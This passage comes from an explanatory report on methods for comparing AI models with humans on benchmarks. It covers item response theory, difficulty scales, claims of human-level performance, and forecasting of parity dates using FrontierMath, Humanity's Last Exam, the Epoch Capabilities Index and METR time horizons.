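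Because each question has the same difficulty and discrimination for both groups, these abilities can't reveal a reversal either. Raw scores by category could, but people also led in those. For example, they scored 39.4% at naming music, while the models scored 5.4%.

The link between the groups is weak, because the study collected only 1,517 human answers. At least 84% of the questions therefore had no human answer, and their difficulties depend entirely on the models. Participants could also use the categories to choose questions that suited their expertise, which probably raised the human score.

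The multiple-choice results suggest another problem, because models averaged 15.7% on questions with four options, where guessing would give 25%. Kabir and colleagues attribute this to models preferring plausible wrong options. But without the audio, models scored only 1.3%, which is too low for wrong choices to be a likely explanation. The models may often have refused to choose, or answered in a form that earned no credit. A few unfair questions could not reverse a gap of almost three units, but its size is uncertain.

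### Scales that don't depend on anyone's answers

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* bases difficulty on written rubrics for 18 scales, each covering one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. The rubrics describe levels from 0 to "5 or above" and give three example items for each level. GPT-4o used them to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of items, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

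A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items on which no other demand has a higher level. This ability is meant to stay the same when the mix of items changes. For instance, Llama 3.1 405B scored 62% on the items selected for natural science. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest items would lower its score to below 40%, but its ability would remain 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change.

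Ranking reversals can appear on these scales because each model has its own success curve for each demand, and some of the curves cross. A model's knowledge depends mostly on its size, while models trained to reason step by step do better on logic and quantitative problems. The rubrics could be used to compare people with models, but all 15 test takers in the paper were language models.

Ratings can predict poorly who will fail an item, so the scales need to be tested. Some evidence that they predict success comes from a simple classifier that used the 18 ratings and a measure of how easy each item was to guess. Given one item that a model solved and one that it failed, the classifier gave the solved item the higher chance of success 84% of the time. On benchmarks not in its training data, it did so 75% of the time. A language model trained on the text of the questions did equally well on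 familiar benchmarks but fell to 69% on new ones.

The sequence puzzles in Hernández-Orallo's new C-test go further, since their difficulty does not depend on raters. Let t be the visible terms of a sequence and s the terms that follow. The difficulty in bits is

Kt(s|t) = min over p of [c(p|t) + log₂ τ(p|t)]

Here p is a hint or description from which a small reference model can work out the missing terms. The value of c is lower for wording to which the reference model assigns higher probability given t, and τ is the number of tokens it uses to find the answer. Each additional bit doubles the work a systematic search for the solution might need.

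A valid puzzle must also have one clearly simplest continuation. The sequence a, b, b, c, c fails because two rules that are about equally simple give different next terms. Writing the nth letter n times gives c, while writing a once and every later letter twice gives d. Of 151 candidate puzzles, 51 passed all the checks when Qwen3-14B was the reference model.

The C-test could reveal reversals because each test taker has its own curve of success against difficulty, and the difficulty scale does not depend on the results. From the published thresholds for two-thirds and one-third success, we can calculate that the curves of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 cross at about 106 bits. Fable leads by about 2 points on the easiest puzzles, and Opus leads by about 9 points at 165 bits. With only 51 puzzles, these leads could easily be due to chance. No people took the test, so it can't yet show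 how they compare with models.

Bits seem less arbitrary than the units of IRT, and Hernández-Orallo treats them as a scale with a true zero. But the bit values depend heavily on the reference model. GPT-5.6 Sol reaches 50% success at about 160 bits when the reference model is Qwen3-14B, 150 when it is Phi-4 and 240 when it is the smaller Qwen3-8B. The three reference models certified different sets of puzzles, which may explain part of the difference. The puzzles also rely on English-language and mostly Western knowledge, so a puzzle with few bits could still be hard for many people.

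### Four claims of human-level performance

When someone describes a model as "human-level", they could mean several different things.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Changes that could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher average on a stated mix | Both scores on the same items, with standard errors | More easy or hard items, different content, or more items that favour people |
| Higher in every difficulty band | Scores for each band, with a neutral measure of difficulty | Different content within a band, or items outside the tested range |
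| Higher than a stated share of a stated population | Individual scores from a representative sample | Different content, or different difficulty if slopes vary |
| Equally reliable on easy items | Many attempts at easy items by both sides | New kinds of easy item on which the model slips |

The weakest of these claims is that a model has a higher average score than humans. For example, GPT-4V's raw-score lead over Korean students applies only to those 88 items. Even a claim this narrow must include how the human average was computed, as the different human scores for ARC-AGI-3 show.

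A lead in every difficulty band is a stronger claim, because it implies a lead on every mix of those bands as long as each band's content stays the same, but it takes much more data to establish. Suppose a model's true lead is 10 points in each of five bands, with success rates near 70%. With 170 items per band, the standard error of each lead is about 5 points. The overall lead is almost certain to be statistically significant, but the chance that all five band leads are significant is only about 11%. With 670 items per band, that chance is about 95%. Evaluators also should not sort items by one side's results, because this favours the other side on the hard items.

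Reporting the share of a population that a model outscores avoids the problems of averaging unlike people, because on a single scale that share stays about the same for any mix of items. The ENEM results allow such a comparison because the exam authority publishes individual answers. Taschetto and Fileto compared the models with 665,421 candidates and put the strongest, such as OpenAI's o3, in the top 1%. That rank applies to people who took a university entrance exam, and it would be different among all adults or among experts, even on the same items.

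None of the other claims implies that a model is reliable on easy items. A model could lead people by 20 points overall and still fail one in fifty trivial items that people almost never miss. Small differences in reliability matter when a task has many steps. If a task requires 100 steps to all succeed, a test taker that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes the task 90% of the time, but one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it only 37% of the time.

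Demonstrating such reliability takes many attempts. After 300 correct answers in a row, evaluators can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 1%. People also remember items they have seen, so evaluators need variants of each item, like the prompt families in Humanity's First Exam. Variants reveal errors on the same kind of task, but not on easy tasks that nobody thought to include.

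### One general ability or the shape of the curve

Many researchers prefer a single number for overall ability. They argue that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so one general ability accounts for most of the differences in their scores. The C-test provides some support for this view. Across ten models, ability on its sequence puzzles correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. But these models differed widely in strength, which makes a high correlation more likely.

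*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that evaluators should instead measure generality, meaning how broadly and reliably a model performs. It rejects the assumption that high scores reveal a single underlying trait called intelligence. It also argues that an average hides the shape of the success curve and so can't predict which of two models would do better on a harder benchmark.

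This argument is sound, but the formula that Dhar and colleagues use for the shape is not. They define generality as 1/S, where

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty weighted by success. Suppose one agent solves every item up to difficulty 10, while another solves half the items at each difficulty up to 10. S is 9.1 for the first agent and 6.5 for the second, so the first agent counts as less general, and solving hard tasks lowers an agent's measured generality.

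A better formula measures how gradually the success curve falls. For a curve that never rises with difficulty, this is

S² = 2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − (∫ ψ(h) dh)²

S is now 0 for the agent that solves everything up to difficulty 10, because its curve falls all at once, and 5 for the agent that solves half the items.

Measuring generality still requires choosing items. Dhar and colleagues also define generality as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks, and choosing a different distribution can change which model is more general.

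Evidence also suggests that measuring a single ability leaves out important differences. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) analysed models' results on MMLU-Pro and found four main dimensions, which roughly correspond to multi-step quantitative problems, factual recall, conceptual understanding and applied judgment. These labels are tentative because GPT-5 suggested them after reading the most typical items. Scores on the quantitative items were more closely related to results on two other hard reasoning benchmarks than scores on the recall and conceptual items were. Human abilities also vary by subject, and in the four-ability model of ENEM, mathematics and natural sciences correlated at only 0.42.

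Both sides can be partly right. Suppose models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points, and general ability explains 80% of the variance. The gap between the scores of two models with equal general ability would still have a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. A single number is therefore good for separating weak models from strong ones but unreliable for comparing models that are close together.

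A single score is even less reliable for comparing models with people than for comparing models with each other. A general ability found among models may not exist among people, and the two groups only partly agree on which items are hard. Evaluators should therefore report scores for each difficulty band and kind of content. A single score is enough if accuracy changes with difficulty at the same rate for people and the model, and they have similar strengths.

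### Publishing results for each item

Testing for differential item functioning, comparing difficulty bands and estimating slopes all require a record of which test takers got which items right, so an average score is not enough. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should publish such records by default, along with the items, test conditions and responses. Its archive, OpenEval, has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. It stores the original item separately from the prompt that the model received, so researchers can check whether a change in score might come from the test conditions.

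The archive includes results for bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests. One bAbI task asks which animal someone is afraid of and is meant to test simple deduction. When the researchers grouped its items by models' results, the groups matched the correct answers almost perfectly. One group contained items whose answer was "sheep", another contained "wolf" items, and a third contained mostly "mouse" and "cat" items. Some models may tend to answer "wolf" regardless of the question, perhaps because wolves are frightening in real life. A benchmark with more "wolf" answers could then rank those models higher even if the deductions were no easier.

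The most serious objection is that published items can end up in training data and inflate later scores. The paper argues that developers could use the archive to remove known items from their data, and that outsiders could use it to investigate suspicious results. The first use depends on developers' cooperation. A more convincing suggestion is to keep some items private or publish them only after a fixed delay. Another objection is the extra work. Evaluators would not need to run the models again, because they already have the responses, but someone would have to convert and check the data and pay to maintain the archive.

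Human answers are harder to obtain. Fang and colleagues needed a test with a clearly defined population, public items, and either people's answers or item parameters. Among academic tests, they found that only certain years of TIMSS and its reading counterpart, PIRLS, could readily be used without a formal agreement. Organisations that run large tests often keep their items secret for commercial reasons or to reuse them in later years. Builders of new benchmarks could collect people's answers while the items are private, test models on the same items, and publish both sets of answers after a delay.

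## How the choice of items changes forecasts

A parity date is the date when a model's score on a given set of items reaches the human score. Forecasters often estimate it by extending a line through past benchmark scores. The shape of that line depends on how fast models improve and on how the benchmark's items are spread from easy to hard.

### From a difficulty distribution to a score over time

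Suppose a model's success curve is so steep that the model solves every item below its ability and none above it. Its score is then the share of items that are easier than its ability. If F(b) is the share of items with a difficulty of at most b, and θ(t) is the model's ability at time t, the score is

S(t) = F(θ(t))

As ability grows steadily, the score therefore follows F, the cumulative distribution of item difficulty. The score rises quickly across difficulty levels with many items and stays flat across levels with none. If the chance of solving an item rises more gradually with ability, the score changes more smoothly, because the model solves some items above its ability and misses some below it.

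In this example, the model has a slope of 4 and its ability rises by one unit a year, starting from 0.

| Difficulty of the items | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 4 | 4% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 96% |
| All at 2 | 0% | 2% | 50% | 98% | 100% |
| Half at 0.5, half at 3.5 | 6% | 44% | 50% | 56% | 94% |

The model improves at the same rate in all three rows. On the second benchmark, a forecaster who sees 2% after a year might think the items are far too hard for the model, but it will solve almost all of them two years later. On the third, the score rises by only 12 points between years 1 and 3, which looks like stagnation, and then rises by 38 points in a single year.

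A sudden jump in a score can mean that many items are similarly difficult or that progress has sped up, and we can't tell which from one benchmark's average scores. Esposito and Zhang expect most benchmarks to have a long tail of hard items. If they are right, scores should usually rise more slowly near the top.

### Parity dates

On items of difficulty b, a model with slope α_M ties with a human of slope α_H when α_M(θ_M − b) = α_H(θ_H − b). Solving for the model's ability gives

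θ_M = b + (α_H / α_M) × (θ_H − b)

Under the Rasch model the slopes are equal, so item difficulty b cancels out and the model and humans tie when their abilities are equal (θ_M = θ_H). The forecast date of parity is therefore the same for every mix of items.

The human in the example with crossing curves has a slope of 0.5 and θ = 1. For a model with a slope of 2 whose ability rises by one unit a year, the formula becomes θ_M = 0.75b + 0.25. The model reaches parity on easy items (b = −2) when its ability is −1.25, and on hard items (b = 2) three years later, when its ability is 1.75. On benchmarks that mix the two, it reaches parity between those dates.

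| Share of easy items | 100% | 80% | 65% | 50% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability at parity | −1.25 | −0.84 | 0.53 | 1.30 | 1.75 |
| Years after parity on easy items | 0 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The parity date changes most when the share of easy items is between 65% and 80%. In that range, the model has solved nearly all the easy items and hardly any of the hard ones as it nears the human score, so its score is rising slowly. With 65% easy items, the score is rising by only about 4 points a year when it reaches the human score, so a one-point error in the human score would move the parity date by about three months.

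Differences in slope also spread out the dates when models match people on real tasks. The curves reconstructed earlier from METR's data had a slope of 0.37 for people and 0.61 for GPT-5, and people had a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours. A model with GPT-5's slope would match people on 15-minute tasks once its own horizon reached 44 minutes, but on 16-hour tasks only once it reached 3.8 hours. If horizons double every seven months, the model would reach the second point about 16 months after the first.

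Averaging over people of different abilities has the same effect, even if every individual has a Rasch curve. If half of all people have an ability of −2 and half have an ability of 2, as before, an AI model with a Rasch curve that gains one unit of ability a year would overtake their average on items at b = −2 about 1.9 years earlier than on items at b = 2. It would overtake any given person on both kinds of item at the same time.

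A forecast of "human-level mathematics by 2028" is incomplete unless it specifies which items count, whose score the model must reach, how researchers will compute that score, and how much time each side gets. It should also specify the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored above 80% on ARC-AGI-3 with one of ARC Prize's two harnesses and below 80% with the other, so a forecast that it would reach 80% would have been right or wrong depending on the harness.

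### FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

Tier 4 is the hardest part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Just over a year later, models had solved nearly all of it.

| Model | Release | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 13% |
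| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 87.8% (revised set) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% (revised set) |

The first two scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The other two come from OpenAI's announcement of Astra, as reported by the software company Vellum.

According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark in June 2026 with 43 Tier 4 problems, two of them public. The main scores use only the private problems, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 out of 41. Earlier scores were out of 48. If the revision had only removed seven problems that GPT-5.4 Pro had failed, its score would have risen from 38% to 44%. The change of items therefore probably explains only a small part of the jump to 87.8%, although corrected answers could have added more.

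Even within the first version, the score varied with the choice of problems. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to 28 of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI held out the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could access and 55% of the held-out ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if access had inflated the score, and Epoch AI did not find the difference statistically significant. But if people had scored 40% on both groups, a forecaster would have announced parity in March 2026 using the held-out problems but not using the others.

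Prediction markets underestimated progress on Tier 4. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* covered the best score by the end of 2026. In or before February, its prices implied a median of about 64% and a 4% chance of at least 90%. By early May, the median had risen only to about 68%, and the chance of at least 90% was still 4%. Fable 5, released in June, passed that median more than six months before the deadline. By mid-June, another Manifold market, *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, implied a 98.9% chance that the score would reach 80%.

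Under the rules of the Manifold question on the best score, a revised Tier 4 would count if it was of comparable difficulty, so traders who bought in February were forecasting a score on problems that Epoch AI had not yet finalised. Metaculus took forecasts of the top scores before September 2026 in *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, but it annulled the part on Tier 4, so those forecasts ended without a result.

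Forecasters had done much better a year earlier. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Score at time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
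| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |

The hardest items help explain the one overestimate, on SWE-bench Verified. Some forecasters predicted a score close to the maximum, arguing that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. But in Epoch AI's runs of many models, 13% of the problems had never been solved by any model. A forecaster who knew that would have had good reason to expect slower progress near the maximum.

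A benchmark made only of hard items can lead to forecasts that are too low, because scores near zero give little information about how far models are from success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Results published soon after the survey closed suggested that this was far too low.

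Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen more slowly. The best score was 8% in early 2025, and in November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. If the log-odds of a right answer had risen steadily between those scores, the best score would have passed 50% in about April 2026. By this rough interpolation, Phan and colleagues' tentative forecast of the end of 2025 was a few months too early.

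On the same log-odds scale, Tier 4 scores rose about three times as fast as scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Faulty answer keys account for some of the difference. If the 15.4% of answers that experts dispute were all wrong, so that models could not get credit for those questions, the ratio would fall to about 2.4. The exam's range of subjects probably matters more, since questions from over a hundred fields are likely to vary more in difficulty for models than a few dozen research problems in mathematics. The two benchmarks also rank models differently. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 but came last on Humanity's Last Exam in the same set of tables.

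Filtering can also distort the start of a score history. The exam's filter lowered the scores of the models used for filtering more than those of later models, so part of the early rise in scores would have occurred even if ability had not grown.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One way around the limits of a single benchmark is to join many of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It works like the two-parameter IRT model, but with a whole benchmark in place of an item:

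score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which depends on how much its items vary in difficulty. If the items are all about equally hard, the curve is steep, and Epoch AI expects the benchmark to saturate quickly. A benchmark whose items vary widely in difficulty has a shallower curve and can separate models over a larger range of capability.

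Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Because many models were tested on several benchmarks, the benchmarks of medium difficulty link the easy ones to the hard ones. This lets forecasters measure progress over a long period, which they couldn't do with an easy or a hard benchmark alone. GPT-2 and much stronger early models would all score 0% on FrontierMath, while o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

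The resulting capability estimates rose roughly in a straight line, at 0.55 units a year for the best models. The estimation did not use dates, so it did not assume this trend. The published index rescales the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, so 0.55 units is about 13 points. Epoch AI later calculated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning.

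The latest scores are above that trend. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, and a few days later it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. Extending Ho and colleagues' 0.55 units a year from GPT-5's release in August 2025 would have given about 166 or 167 by November 2026. Ho and colleagues had already found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low, because reasoning models arrived just afterwards.

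The ECI does not remove the effect of item choice. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares separate scores for two subjects.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

An index with more software benchmarks could put Fable 5.1 first. Old scores can also change, because Epoch AI refits the whole statistical model when new results come in. Astra's overall score had risen from 166 to 169 by November, which equals more than two months of progress at 14 points a year. Anyone making a forecast about the ECI should therefore state which version of the index will be used to settle it.

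Ho and colleagues used average scores because many benchmarks do not publish results for each item. They acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double the weight of its items, even though the items are the same. Average scores also don't show how item difficulties are distributed. The formula represents every benchmark with a smooth S-shaped curve, so it can't represent a plateau like the one on the benchmark with items at 0.5 and 3.5.

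Such a curve can be far off, as it was on FrontierMath Tier 4. GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro have ECI scores of 150.3 and 158.6. A logistic curve through their two Tier 4 scores predicts 54% for Fable 5, which has an ECI score of 162.5, but Fable 5 got 87.8%. Removing seven unsolved problems from the earlier results would raise the prediction only to 62%. The remaining problems may be similar in difficulty, or Fable 5 may be unusually good at mathematics for its overall score. The ECI scores are also uncertain, with 90% intervals of about three points either way. Ho and colleagues had suspected that they were overestimating the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since hardly any model had yet done well on them. Overestimating difficulty would make a forecast predict high scores later than they occur.

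### Placing people on the index

The 179 test takers in the original fit were all AI models. Nothing in the formula prevents us from adding people, since a human score on a benchmark can be converted into a capability:

C = D_b + ln(S / (1 − S)) / α_b

Different benchmarks may give different estimates of the human level on the ECI scale. Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 160 and the same slope of 0.2, and people score 80% on both. The human level is then about 147 on the first benchmark and 167 on the second. A model gaining 14 points a year would reach the first level about 1.4 years before the second, and an average of the two levels would match neither benchmark's.

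Models' results are also inconsistent across benchmarks, but less so than people's. Ho and colleagues' formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in model scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. There is less reason to expect such a good fit for people, because the items they find hard only partly match those that are hard for models. Epoch AI also requires at least four benchmark results per model, so a fair human entry would need results from the same kind of people on at least four benchmarks.

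A direct comparison on the tasks of interest is more useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two models at the top of the ECI. This is consistent with their high scores, because the index does not mark a human level.

### Item response scaling laws

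Scaling laws predict a model's performance from the computing power used to train it. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, combine them with IRT. They found that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and they then calculate the benchmark score item by item:

θ = u × log(compute) + v

S = (1/N) × Σ σ(a_j(θ − b_j))

Here u and v are fitted numbers, and a_j and b_j are the discrimination and difficulty of item j. This is the smoothed version of S(t) = F(θ(t)), with compute in place of time. A plateau or a jump in the difficulty distribution will appear in the predicted curve, whereas the ECI loses this information.

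Truong and colleagues tested the method on 6,612 saved versions of small language models, with up to a billion parameters, and 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. They wanted to predict from smaller models which of several sets of training data would give the best results at full size. They recorded the probability that a model gave to the right answer, which contains more information than whether it answered correctly. After estimating the item parameters once, they needed only 50 questions per benchmark to estimate a new model's ability. The method matched the best older method on three benchmarks and beat it on four.

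On the other three benchmarks, the method found no useful trend. Truong and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in item difficulty. Items of similar difficulty measure ability well only in a narrow range. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, item difficulties had a standard deviation of only 0.19, compared with 0.55 on the harder part of ARC, the school science benchmark.

The most useful result for forecasting is that easy items could predict scores on hard ones. Truong and colleagues estimated each model's ability from the easier half of a benchmark, then predicted how its score on the harder half would grow with compute. The predictions were close to the actual scores. The method also worked for predicting scores on the hard part of ARC from the easy part and, in a smaller test with repeated attempts, from one year's AIME mathematics contest to the next. This is good evidence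 that a single scale works fairly well among similar models.

But the method requires knowing in advance how difficult the hard items are, which Truong and colleagues estimated from other models' answers. It could not have predicted the rise on Tier 4 from the results available at launch, when most of its problems had never been answered correctly. It also can't by itself predict when models will match people, because no people took part in the study and people's curve may have a different slope.

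Item difficulty also determines how much repeated attempts help. If a model solves an item with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. On a benchmark where p is 0.5 for half the items and 0.01 for the rest, ten attempts raise the score from 26% to 55%, and 100 attempts raise it to 82%. If every item instead had the average p of 0.255, ten attempts would raise the score to 95%. A forecaster who doesn't know the mix of item difficulties could badly misjudge how much more computing power at test time will raise the score.

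### Is a growth rate safer than a level?

METR's time horizon depends on which tasks METR uses. A common reply is that the growth rate matters more than the level, and Kwa and colleagues give a good reason for trusting the growth rate more. Tasks that are unusually easy for their length raise every model's horizon, but if they raise every horizon by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, and 204 days when they required 80% success.

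The reply works only if the error is the same at every task length. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks. They suggest that SWE-bench's time estimates may be especially low for the easier tasks, because the estimates are for programmers who already know the software. Suppose two tasks take 30 minutes and two hours, but are estimated at 5 minutes and 80 minutes. Two doublings of task length then look like four. If the estimates stretched the whole range of task lengths this much, the measured doubling time would halve, which is enough to explain the whole difference.

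Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which has a similar effect. A model whose ability grows steadily would move through this stretch quickly and then seem to slow down.

The subject of the tasks also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, and a mathematics index fitted to results for individual questions. On these, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, which may be why recent training methods have helped less there. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect.

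How much these errors matter depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. If a measured horizon is too long by a factor of k, the forecast date moves by log₂ k doubling times, however distant the target, while the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with each doubling. For example, o3's horizon of 110 minutes is 6.5 doublings short of one month of work (167 hours). With a doubling time of 143 days, a tenfold error in the horizon moves the forecast date for reaching one month by about 1.3 years, and so does using a doubling time of 70 days instead. An error in the horizon matters more for closer targets, including most parity dates, and an error in the doubling time matters more for distant ones.

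Recent forecasts seem to have relied on an old growth rate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. This implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as Kwa and colleagues' long-run trend. When the ECI launched, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that ratio, growth of 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months and an 80% horizon of about 6 hours by the end of 2026.
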